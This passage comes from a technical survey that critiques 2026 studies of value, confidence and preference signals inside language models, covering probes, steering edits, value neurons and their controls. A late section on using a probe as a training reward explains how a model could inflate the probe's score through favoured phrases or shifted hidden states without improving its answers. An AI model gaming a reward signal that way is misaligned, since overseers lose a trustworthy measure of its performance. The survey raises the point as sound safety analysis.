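Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use the same example to warn neuroscientists about classifiers trained on brain recordings. One channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, the other records only the heartbeat, and the best classifier gives both equal weight. A surgeon who took large weights as a sign of where a function is located might cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues describe how to convert a linear readout into the pattern that the signal produces in the data. For a single readout with weights $w$ and a hidden state with covariance matrix $\Sigma_h$, the pattern is

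$$a = \frac{\Sigma_h w}{w^\top \Sigma_h w}$$

In the example, if $v$ and $n$ are independent, $\Sigma_h w = (\text{Var}(v), 0)$ and $w^\top \Sigma_h w = \text{Var}(v)$, so $a = (1,0)$.

Pushing along the pattern doesn't always change the choice either. If the choice depended only on the second coordinate, adding $(1,0)$ would have no effect. In general, adding $d$ changes the output of a linear policy with weights $u$ by $u \cdot d$, and a probe provides no information about $u$.

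The gap between reading and steering also appears outside agents. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference, which is the average hidden state for one class minus the average for the other. In the two-coordinate example, the mean difference between high-value and low-value states points along $(1,0)$.

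### Natural Value Transport

Luo and colleagues' alternative to the readout direction is Natural Value Transport (NVT), which estimates how the hidden state changes when values change. They collect pairs of cases, record the difference in value $\Delta v_i$ and the difference in hidden state $\Delta h_i$ for each pair, and fit a matrix $B$ that predicts the second from the first:

$$B = \arg\min_B \sum_i w_i \lVert \Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert B\rVert^2$$

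Here $w_i$ balances the training pairs and $\lambda$ penalises large entries in $B$. They steer towards a desired change in value $\delta v$ by adding $B\,\delta v$ to the hidden state. In the two-coordinate example, this regression gives $(1,0)$, apart from the effect of the penalty.

Each Grid pair consists of two versions of a prompt that differ in one cell, which is marked as an obstacle in one and free in the other. The value difference comes from the probe's predictions for the two versions. Each WebShop pair consists of two products on the same page, and their values come from the sampled continuations.

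Luo and colleagues measured how much each edit raised the log-probability of the action favoured by the readout, relative to the alternative, as they increased the edit's strength. They compared NVT with four other edits:

- The calibrated probe edit pushes along the readout direction. In Grid, it is the smallest edit that produces the desired change in the decoded values.
- The same-norm probe edit has the same direction but is as long as the NVT edit. It tests whether the calibrated edit fails only because it is small.
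- Shuffled NVT tests whether the learned match between values and hidden states matters. In Grid, Luo and colleagues shuffled the pairing of value differences with hidden-state differences and refitted $B$. In WebShop, they fitted $B$ normally and then scrambled its coordinates.
- The random edit has the same length as NVT and an arbitrary direction.

The calibrated edit had little effect at any layer. The same-norm edit moved choices towards the favoured action at some layers, but not consistently across tasks, so the calibrated edit failed partly because of its size. NVT had a more consistent effect, concentrated in the later layers, and neither the shuffled nor the random edits reproduced it consistently. However, the WebShop shuffle is a weak control that adds little to the random edit, because scrambling a vector's coordinates produces something close to a random direction.

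The controls show that NVT's direction matters, but the reason may not be value. When a cell changes from free to blocked, the best move may change, and so may the move the model is about to choose. By the later layers, the hidden state at the last token may already reflect that choice. NVT would pick up this difference too, and adding it back could shift the choice simply by inserting "go left". The edit could also carry the narrower information that the cell above is blocked. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing a cell in the prompt may alter more than value. Fitting NVT only on pairs in which the model's choice stays the same would remove the simplest form of this confound.

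The edits were also large. In Grid, an edit of strength 1 corresponds to a one-step change in the difference between two moves. For the full runs, Luo and colleagues used a strength of 12.5 with both Qwen models and 4 with GPT-OSS-20B. Two legal moves never differ by more than 2 steps, so these edits were two to six times the largest possible difference. An effect at that strength does not show whether the model relies on this direction in normal operation.

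### Steering whole episodes

Luo and colleagues then combined the probe with NVT. At each decision, the probe identifies the better action and NVT pushes the hidden state towards it. The model still produces the action, whereas the outside selectors in the robot studies chose among finished candidates.

| Environment and model | Episodes | Unsteered | Steered | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
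| Grid success, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 14% | 30% | 24.2% |
| Grid success, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 58% | 64% | 16.9% |
| Grid success, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 59% | 68% | 37.3% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| WebShop reward, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| WebShop reward, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

All six results improved, but one rule in Grid makes those gains hard to attribute to steering. If the model proposed moving off the board or into a known obstacle, Luo and colleagues replaced the move with the legal move that the readout scored highest. The readout is right at least about 98% of the time, so illegal proposals were nearly always replaced with good moves. An edit that merely damaged the model's output could therefore raise the success rate, because more of the moves would come from the readout.

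Luo and colleagues don't state how many illegal moves they replaced, or whether they also replaced them in the unsteered runs. The unsteered success rates of 14%, 58% and 59% are close to the 13%, 55% and 58% the models achieved across all 1,400 maps, so the two sets of runs probably followed the same rules. But Luo and colleagues don't specify how they handled illegal moves in those earlier runs either. A run with the replacement rule and no steering would show how much the rule contributed.

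It would also help to run whole episodes with random edits, because the controls for NVT covered only the models' preferences at single decisions. In Grid, the prompt contains no record of earlier moves. If a model always takes its top choice, and its top choice in each of two neighbouring cells is to move to the other, it will go back and forth until time runs out. Almost any disturbance could break such a loop. Qwen2.5-7B looped in 85% of its unsteered runs and had by far the largest gain in Grid. Random choice alone also helped Pi0.5 on the plate task.

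The two smaller Grid gains could also be due to chance. Luo and colleagues ran both conditions on the same 100 maps, so statistical significance depends on how many maps changed from failure to success and how many changed the other way. They report only the totals. For GPT-OSS-20B, the net gain was six maps, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03 if six improved and none got worse, but about 0.18 if ten improved and four got worse.

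The WebShop samples are larger, and no replacement rule applies there. The biggest gain, for Qwen2.5-32B, could come from fewer invalid actions, such as clicks on unavailable products, rather than from better product choices. The share of invalid actions fell from 9.7% to 6.2%, and wasting fewer steps could raise the reward by itself. Invalid actions became slightly more common for the other two models, so this can't explain their gains of 0.03 and 0.04.

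### Acting on a wrong map

A model may also choose badly because it represents the situation inaccurately. Arghal and colleagues tested this by training a small nonlinear probe to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states. The decoded maps had about 70% of cells correct. Arghal and colleagues then checked whether each of the model's moves was optimal on the true grid and on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial fraction of failures come from inaccurate representations.

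That figure needs a baseline. Two of the four moves are often optimal, so a move that is wrong on the true grid has a fair chance of being right on any distorted map. Maps decoded from other states, with errors of similar size, would show how high that chance is. The model's moves also fitted the true grid better than the decoded map, at about 87% against 82.5%. Moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the true grid 61% to 87% of the time, depending on the grid's size. Many of the map's errors must therefore come from the probe, not the model. Harding's misrepresentation criterion requires distinguishing between these two sources of error.

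A wrong map is unlikely to cause most errors in Luo and colleagues' small grids, because even a linear probe recovers nearly every cell. But these models seem to do particularly badly when they have to discover the obstacles. Arghal and colleagues had tried partly hidden grids and abandoned them because GPT-OSS-20B kept backtracking and heading for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. In its written reasoning, the model focused on its current position and almost never considered its past moves. The error rates in Grid may therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave in more familiar tasks.

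### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure the mismatch between what GPT-OSS-20B encodes and what it does. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on one fixed 9 by 9 grid. Probes estimated the model's belief $q(s)$, a probability for each possible state. A second model, $g(s)$, gave each state a score, fitted so that the agent's actions tended to lead to high-scoring states. The gap for an action $a$ is the expected score lost by not choosing the best one:

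$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state that the action leads to. The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, although the decoded beliefs became less precise.

$g$ is fitted to the agent's choices, so it measures preference rather than expected return. It also predicts those choices poorly. On held-out states with four possible actions, it was right 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. A gap calculated from a poor model of preferences will be large even if the agent is perfectly consistent. The scores before and after reasoning also come from separate fits and may not share a scale, so the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 is weak evidence that the agent became more consistent.

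Okcu and colleagues also fitted the same kind of model to the actions of an optimal planner. In a four-room grid, the fitted model's accuracy rose from 45.4% with the agent's actions to 96.0% with the planner's. This resembles Luo and colleagues' finding, since the hidden states support the right choices better than they support the agent's own. But the planner's actions are also much easier to fit, because they all follow from a single table of distances to the goal, while the agent's are partly random and may not follow from any table.

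Their experiments on the model's written reasoning provide clearer evidence about how it chooses. They stopped the reasoning at many points and made the model answer immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. When they gave the model reasoning from a different situation, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that had followed that reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move in the current situation. Luo and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B before it had written any reasoning. Some of its errors may therefore arise during the reasoning, long after the point where the probe finds the better move. This doesn't explain the Qwen models' errors, because those models answer directly.

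Edits to hidden states had much less effect than edits to the text. Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move to the last 12 tokens of reasoning, and the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing the hidden states of all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. Arghal and colleagues replaced hidden states with those from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. The model's action never changed in 456 attempts when they did this at one layer, but always changed when they did it at every layer.

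A likely reason Okcu and colleagues' edits failed is that, after an edit at one layer, the model can still get the original information from unedited layers and other tokens in the prompt. Luo and colleagues also edited a single layer, yet they changed 16.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's decisions in Grid, perhaps because their edits were about twice as large as the largest natural change. Okcu and colleagues note that they had no steering direction known to work in the model they tested, so their failed edits don't show that the model doesn't use the information the probes found.

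## Value signals in reasoning models, and whether they are confidence

A researcher can calculate the value of every move on a small grid, but not the value of a half-finished solution to a mathematics problem. Work on reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, therefore usually relies on whether the final answer is right. The value of a partial solution is then the probability that it will end in the right answer, which many people would call the model's confidence. Two papers from 2026 report value signals inside language models that solve such problems, but most of their evidence would look the same if the signals were confidence or something simpler.

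### A direction from a guessing game

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a representation of value in Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. They needed text in which the chance of success changes at a known point, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations based on a guessing game. The player rewrites a series of paragraphs to satisfy the same hidden criterion, such as containing a dash, and gets only +1 or −1 as feedback. Between the second and the sixth paragraph, the player discovers the criterion, and from then on satisfies it at the first attempt.

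To build the value axis, Jiang and colleagues took the first paragraph after the discovery and split it at the token that satisfies the criterion. They averaged Qwen's hidden states over the tokens after the split and subtracted the average over the tokens before it:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^c_{\text{post}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}^c_{\text{post}}}\mathbf{h}_t-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^c_{\text{pre}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}^c_{\text{pre}}}\mathbf{h}_t\right)$$

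Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of conversations. The score of a new text is the average cosine between $\mathbf{v}$ and the hidden state at each token. On 25 criteria not used to build the axis, this score separated the tokens after the split from those before it with an AUROC above 0.95.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tokens after the split always come later in the paragraph. A direction that encoded only how much of the paragraph Qwen had read would also score well. Paragraphs from before the discovery would serve as a control, since in those the player inserts a wrong feature at a similar place and earns nothing.

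Value also probably doesn't change much at the split. The player has already worked out the criterion and is about to satisfy it, so the expected reward is close to 1 on both sides of the dash. The paragraph, however, meets the requirement only after the dash. Qwen's own estimate could still rise there, because it is reading a conversation that another model wrote and may be less sure of the outcome. But the contrast fits "the requirement is met" at least as well as "success is likely".

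### Stated confidence, backtracking and code

The axis carries over to other tasks. Qwen attempted 455 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and Jiang and colleagues asked it whether its answer was correct. The projection on the axis was higher when they filled in "yes" as the reply than when they filled in "no". The pattern reversed when they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, so the axis doesn't just track agreement. Even before the reply, the projection separated problems on which Qwen mostly said yes from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75.

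They also collected 4,550 attempts at these problems. Qwen backtracked at least once in 1,584 of them, which they detected from phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck". These attempts had lower projections than the others at the same point in the text, and the projection dropped sharply just before the backtracking began.

This evidence relates the axis to Qwen's statements about its success. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether the projection predicts which AIME answers were right. On code, they did compare working solutions to 225 programming problems with damaged versions, and the working code had a higher projection on average. Shuffling the lines lowered the projection by 1.05 standard deviations and shortening all variable names to single letters lowered it by 0.69, while real bugs and syntax errors had smaller effects. Renaming variables makes a program ugly but doesn't stop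 it from working, so an estimate of success should fall more for a bug than for renaming. A measure of how familiar the text looks could easily do the opposite.

Jiang and colleagues then steered Qwen along the axis. Steering towards high value made it predict more often that a partial solution would turn out right, backtrack in a smaller share of attempts, and write shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

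One of their examples shows that this has little to do with being right. The task is to decide whether repeatedly sorting parts of one string can turn it into another. Unsteered, Qwen wrote a short program. With positive steering it wrote the same program without type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes), and with negative steering it wrote a different one with a long, rambling comment. All three programs return no for turning "21" into "12", although sorting "21" gives "12", so the steering changed how much Qwen explained a wrong solution.

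### Value neurons and what ablating them breaks

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a small set of "value neurons", named after those in animal brains, holds a model's estimate of its success. A neuron here is one coordinate of the hidden state. To find these coordinates, Xu and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe $V$ to minimise the temporal difference error, the mismatch between successive predictions:

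$$\delta_t = \begin{cases} r - V(s_T) & \text{at the last token} \\ \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) & \text{at earlier tokens}\end{cases}$$

The reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if not. The probe's accuracy stayed about the same when its input was cut to the 1% of coordinates on which its weights had the largest total size.

For the intervention, they used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning. The model solves 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They set 1% of the coordinates in one layer to zero and tested the model again.

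| Layer | Value neurons | Neurons from a probe trained only on the final reward | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 74.8% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 69.0% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 53.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 66.4% | 74.6% |

The model clearly depends on the 1%, but the table doesn't show that this is because the 1% encodes value. Many language models have a few hidden-state coordinates with far larger values than the rest, and zeroing those can wreck a model whatever they encode. A random 1% will usually miss them. Such coordinates would also explain why Xu and colleagues found largely the same value neurons with different sets of questions. A fairer control would zero coordinates with similarly large values, or those that matter to a probe for something irrelevant, such as question length.

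An accuracy of 1.2% also looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a value estimate. A model without a value estimate might abandon good solutions or persist with bad ones, but it should still be able to do a one-step sum.

The middle column also raises a problem for the claim. Both probes learn from the same reward, yet ablating the second probe's neurons lowers the score by 8.8 points on average, compared with 54.9 for the temporal difference probe's neurons. Xu and colleagues conclude that the temporal difference probe finds neurons more critical to reasoning. They may be right, but then the damage depends on how they trained the probe as well as on what it predicts.

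The probe can also do well on their accuracy test just by estimating how hard the question is. They test it on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. That state is identical for every attempt at the question, so the probe's output is the same for good and bad attempts. The output is a legitimate estimate of the starting state's value, but it is equally an estimate of the question's difficulty.

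Xu and colleagues also describe "dopamine neurons", which they say respond when things go better or worse than the value neurons predict. To score a neuron, they take its highest smoothed activation in each unexpected success and its lowest in each unexpected failure, then subtract the median of the lows from the median of the highs. A neuron that swings widely in every response would therefore get a high score. To avoid this, the score would need to compare the peaks in successes with the peaks in failures. The rest of the evidence is mostly case studies, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

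### Controlling for output confidence

A language model's output already contains one measure of confidence, the probability it gives to its most likely next token. A probe on hidden states may recover only this probability. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how often this happens, using a probe that predicts the loss on each token. The loss is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.

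The method is partial correlation. If the probe's score $s$ correlates with the target $y$, and both correlate with output confidence $c$, the correlation that remains after removing $c$ is

$$\rho_{sy\cdot c}=\frac{\rho_{sy}-\rho_{sc}\,\rho_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{yc}^2)}}$$

If a score and its target have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with confidence, controlling for confidence reduces the correlation between score and target to 0.22. Carmichael used rank correlations and also controlled for the length of the hidden-state vector. In GPT-2, a small early model, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, with a range of 43.8% to 75.8%.

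Carmichael then added a stricter control, a small network trained to predict the loss from the model's final layer. In GPT-2, 0.140 still remained after this control, so the middle layers held some information that the control couldn't recover from the final layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, nothing remained.

The control also applies to value probes, but the 60% figure doesn't, because the loss on a token is much more closely tied to output confidence than eventual success is. Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuning results show why the control matters. After they trained Qwen on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, the projection rose on solutions to new problems of the same kind but not on a different mathematics benchmark. They interpret this as growing confidence in a domain where the model has improved. But the training also made solutions in that style more probable, so the projection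 could simply reflect the probability of the text. Comparing tokens that the model gave equal probability before and after training would help separate these explanations.

Regressing out output confidence can also remove part of the value signal. This happens if a model becomes more confident in its next token because its solution is going well. A signal that survives this control is therefore good evidence of something beyond output confidence, but the signal may still have represented value even if it disappears.

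### Two controls for position

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a probe to predict which states from written reasoning give the right answer when inserted into a direct-answer run. This probe could rely on a different shortcut, a state's position in the chain of reasoning. So in addition to the label shuffle described for the robot probes, they trained a control on labels that depend only on position.

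| Labels | AUROC, LLaMA 3.1 8B | AUROC, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled among states at the same position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

This added control gives all states at the same position, such as position 40, the same arbitrary label, regardless of the question. A probe can predict these labels only by working out the position, so its score measures how well a linear probe can use position when position alone determines the label. The real probe scores higher, so it is not just a position detector. The shuffle rules out a narrower explanation, that the probe relies mainly on the actual decline in success rate along the chain.

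Neither control accounts for differences between questions. Some questions probably have many more successful states than others, so a probe that only detected easy questions would beat both controls. Testing whether the probe ranks states correctly *within* one chain would rule this out.

Output confidence remains a possible explanation here too. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe does well on Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Carmichael found nothing beyond the output. The targets differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but running Carmichael's control on their probe would help check whether output confidence explains its performance.

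### Confidence that steers backtracking

Jiang and colleagues interpret backtracking as a sign that the model has lowered its estimate of success. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) obtained much the same effect with what they call a confidence direction, which they built from stated confidence.

Cheng and colleagues studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at the points where a model proposes an answer. Between 84% and 89% of attempts contained only one distinct answer, but the model typically proposed it five to nine times before stopping. At each proposal, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. Their confidence direction is the mean hidden state for high ratings minus the mean for low ratings. For comparison, they built a commitment direction from the hidden states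 at final proposals minus those at earlier ones.

The table gives the difference between steering forwards and backwards along each direction, first in the probability that the next word is a backtracking word and then in the confidence rating.

| Model | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, commitment direction | Rating, confidence direction | Rating, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
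| Olmo 3 32B | 0.585 | 0.556 | 4.72 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.645 | 0.641 | 4.29 | 1.22 |
| Distill 32B | 0.744 | 0.814 | 6.09 | 0.56 |

The confidence direction changes backtracking about as much as a direction fitted to backtracking. The commitment direction barely changes the ratings, and the two directions are almost perpendicular. In Olmo, the commitment direction seems to work close to the level of words, since it directly promotes the marker that ends the reasoning.

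So a direction for confidence in the current answer is enough to produce the pattern Jiang and colleagues found. Their axis may still represent something more general than confidence, but its effects on stated confidence and backtracking can't show that it encodes value.

### When confidence and value come apart

Confidence usually refers to whether the model's current answer is right, while value refers to whether its final answer will be. Suppose a proposed answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model always keeps a right answer and corrects 70% of wrong ones. Its confidence in the proposal should be 0.3, but the value of its position is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. The two quantities are close in Cheng and colleagues' data because their models rarely change an answer. They would differ more on problems where a model often starts with a wrong answer and then corrects it.

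A second test needs only the recordings. If the reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the true value satisfies

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t\right]$$

because if the model could expect its chance of success to be higher in a moment, that chance would already be higher now. Value therefore rises in attempts that go well and falls in those that go badly, but its average over all attempts stays level. Cheng and colleagues observed that the confidence in a model's wording typically climbs steadily as it approaches its final answer. If the average over all attempts climbs too, the signal isn't a calibrated probability of success. (The average has to include attempts that have already ended, at their final values, or the harder problems will gradually dominate it. Discounted value can rise as the end approaches.)

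The most direct way to separate value from confidence is to vary the number of points a correct answer earns. If the model earns $R$ points with probability $p$, value is $pR$ while confidence is still $p$. A researcher could offer 1 point or 10 points for the same question and look for a signal that rises with the reward, and more so on easy questions than on hard ones. Since a model may ignore points altogether, the experiment needs a positive control, such as testing whether higher rewards change which question the model attempts first. If they don't, a flat signal is not evidence about how the model represents value.

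Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list. They used direct preference optimisation, which rewards preferred responses over rejected ones. The copies picked their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The share of trials in which that word had the highest projection among the options rose from 21% to 36%. The task had no correct answer, so this result counts against reading the axis narrowly as confidence in correctness. But training also made the word more probable, and Jiang and colleagues didn't control for that.

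Jiang and colleagues also told the trained copies to use their preferred word when naming variables in a program. The programs became shorter, with fewer comments, as they had under positive steering. In copies trained to avoid a word, using it had the opposite effect. They suggest that the word raises confidence in the unrelated coding task. If the training responses consisted of just the chosen word, as in the example they give, the copies may instead have learned to write briefly after using it.

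### What a steering effect leaves open

Steering shows that a model can respond to a direction, which may differ from what the model normally does. In Distill 32B, steering along the confidence direction strongly changes backtracking, but the natural projection on that direction has no correlation with whether the model stops at a given proposal. In the other two models, the correlations are 0.49 and 0.64. In all three, the projection does correlate with the probability of a backtracking word. Cheng and colleagues say their results don't guarantee that models naturally use the direction to the extent that steering applies it.

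An edit can also produce a state that the model never reaches by itself. Suppose Qwen has just made an arithmetic slip, and its hidden state contains both the slip and low confidence. Steering raises the confidence but leaves the slip in place. If such a slip and high confidence never occur together in ordinary use, we can learn little about how the later layers normally work from their response to the combination.

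The size of the edit matters because large edits can break the model. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a strength of 1 equals the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence states, which is at least a natural scale. Jiang and colleagues measured strength as a fraction of the hidden state's total length and went up to 50%. When they repeated their tests at other layers, they excluded any strength at which more than half of the output was degenerate. Some of their edits evidently did break the model, and slightly smaller ones may have made the output less fluent without making it unusable.

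Mehrafarin and Konstas give a clear example of such damage. They averaged the successful hidden states from a question's written reasoning and rotated the model's state towards that average when it answered directly. A single rotation just before the first word gave 80% accuracy in Llama and 82% in Qwen, but rotating fully towards the same average at every word gave 6% in both.

Milder side effects can look like the predicted result. If steering only made Qwen write less, fewer attempts would contain the word "Wait" and programs would have fewer comments. Jiang and colleagues don't report backtracks per thousand words, which would correct the backtracking measure for length, or the results of steering with random vectors of the same magnitude, which would show how much any disturbance of that size changes the output.

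Keeping the signal constant would be more informative than increasing or decreasing it. A researcher could fix the projection at its average throughout an attempt and insert errors into the reasoning. If the model uses the signal to detect problems, it should backtrack less often after an error but still be able to carry out each step.

### Stopping early and choosing among answers

A signal can be useful even if it is only confidence. Cheng and colleagues steered the three models gently towards confidence from the first word, which shortened responses by 8% to 20% on average. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points on average, and Olmo's accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting for 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy but lost about half or more of the reduction in length.

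A simple rule without any hidden states might do better. Since at least 84% of attempts contain only one answer, a program that stopped the model at its first proposal could change the answer in at most 16% of them. It would need to recognise proposals as they appear, which Cheng and colleagues did afterwards with a second language model. Adding a confident sentence to the text is cheaper still, and in all three models it ended the reasoning sooner than steering a single token did. (Cheng and colleagues present the steering as a proof of concept and not as a practical way to save computation.)

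Researchers also use hidden states to choose among several complete answers. For example, SWIFT, a method cited by Xu and colleagues, uses the model's hidden states to score sampled answers and keeps the best. A probe can also act as a critic within a single solution. The model writes several possible next steps, the probe scores the hidden state after each, the program keeps the most promising few, and the cycle repeats.

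A critic should be compared with a baseline that uses the same amount of computation. Drawing 16 answers and taking the most common one helps a lot, even without a probe. If each answer is right 40% of the time and the errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the most common answer will usually be right. A critic that chooses among 16 answers should therefore have to beat a vote among the same 16, not a single answer. A critic that guides a step-by-step search should have to beat a vote among as many complete answers as the same number of tokens could produce.

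The critic must also work without access to the correct answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas's best rotation raised Llama's accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary written reasoning. But they had inserted an average of 185 states per question into the direct-answer run and checked each result against the correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, almost any procedure that tries 185 variations and keeps the successful ones will find the right answer. When they averaged the directions over a whole task, Llama stayed at 46%, and training a model to predict the direction from the question gave no gain either. They present the result as showing what the model's hidden states can reach, and it isn't yet a way to answer new questions.

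Flagging errors for a human to check is an easier goal. Carmichael reports that a probe flagging 20% of answers catches about one in eight confident errors that output confidence misses. Flagging 20% of answers at random would catch about one in five of those errors, so the probe beats random flagging only if the one in eight is a share of some larger group, such as all errors.

### A probe as critic and as reward

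In training, a probe can do one of two jobs, and they make very different demands on it. The safer job is to provide a baseline. Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when the reward $R$ is better than expected and less likely when it is worse:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b(s))\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The baseline $b(s)$ is the expected reward. If $b$ depends on the state but not the action, its contribution averages to zero, so a poor baseline makes learning noisier but doesn't change its average direction.

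Even a probe that detects only difficulty can help with this. In the drawer-and-cup example, replacing a constant baseline with one that depends only on the task would cut the average squared difference between reward and baseline from 0.25 to 0.09. A score like Xu and colleagues', taken before the model starts to write, could provide such a baseline. The usual alternative is to sample several answers to each question and use their average reward. A fair test would give both methods the same total number of generated tokens, including those needed to train the probe.

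The riskier job is to replace the reward. Then the probe's errors become part of the goal, and a probe that selects well among samples can fail badly. Selection only chooses among answers that the model already produces, whereas training changes which answers it produces. A common form of training penalises the model for moving away from its original policy $\pi_0$, and its ideal result is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

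where $s(y)$ is the probe's score for answer $y$ and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that adds 5 to the score without making the answer any better. Among 16 samples, the phrase turns up 0.16% of the time, so selection hardly suffers. Training with $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and it then appears in about 69% of answers.

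In Jiang and colleagues' trained copies of Qwen, a preferred word tended to raise the projection on the value axis even in unrelated sentences. A reward based on that projection would therefore encourage the model to use the word.

A probe on the model's own hidden states has a further problem, because training changes those states. The model could learn to raise the probe's score by shifting its hidden states along the readout direction, without changing its answers. Reading the score from a frozen copy of the model prevents this, but misleading text can still raise the score. Retraining the probe on newly checked answers can correct both kinds of error after they appear, if someone can still tell which answers are right.

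## Probes for what a language model prefers

A model's preferences are easier to measure than its chance of success, because the researcher only has to offer it options and record what it picks. Several studies have fitted a score to these picks and then trained a probe to predict the score from hidden states. "Value" here means preference, not expected return. The probes are accurate, and one of the studies has better controls than most studies of probes for success. But its labels come from the model's own choices, so it is hard to distinguish an evaluation from the choice it is meant to explain.

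### Turning choices into scores

The usual method is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each option as a random quantity that varies around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model chooses A over B whenever A's utility happens to be higher, which has the probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

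where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every option has the same spread, the researcher can choose units in which the denominator is 1, which leaves $\Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$.

Suppose a model picks a short story over a proof 84% of the time, and the proof over a spreadsheet 69% of the time. Since $\Phi(1.0) = 0.84$ and $\Phi(0.5) = 0.69$, the story scores 1.0 above the proof, and the proof scores 0.5 above the spreadsheet. The story is then 1.5 above the spreadsheet, so the model should pick it over the spreadsheet $\Phi(1.5) = 93\%$ of the time. If the model picks it only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

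Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, and their size depends on the units. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets each option's own spread to 1, so an 84% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.41 in its units.

A model may also favour whichever option comes first, so researchers present each pair in both orders. If the model always answers "A", each option averages 50% across the two orders, and the two get equal scores. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) interprets this habit as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt forces a choice.

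### The claim of internal utilities

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

Mazeika and colleagues gave the open models one outcome at a time and trained linear probes on the hidden states to predict the mean and spread of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probes' utilities predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. They conclude that value systems exist inside the models and are not just a pattern in the models' answers.

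The probe results show that utility is decodable, but the trend with size has simpler explanations. Larger models encode text better, so a probe can more easily tell a kayak from an asteroid. Their choices are also more consistent, which makes the labels less noisy. Mazeika and colleagues compare the probes with the fitted utilities but not with probes on a network that only encodes the text, so their result can't show whether the probes detect an evaluation of an outcome or a description of it.

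### Ten thousand tasks

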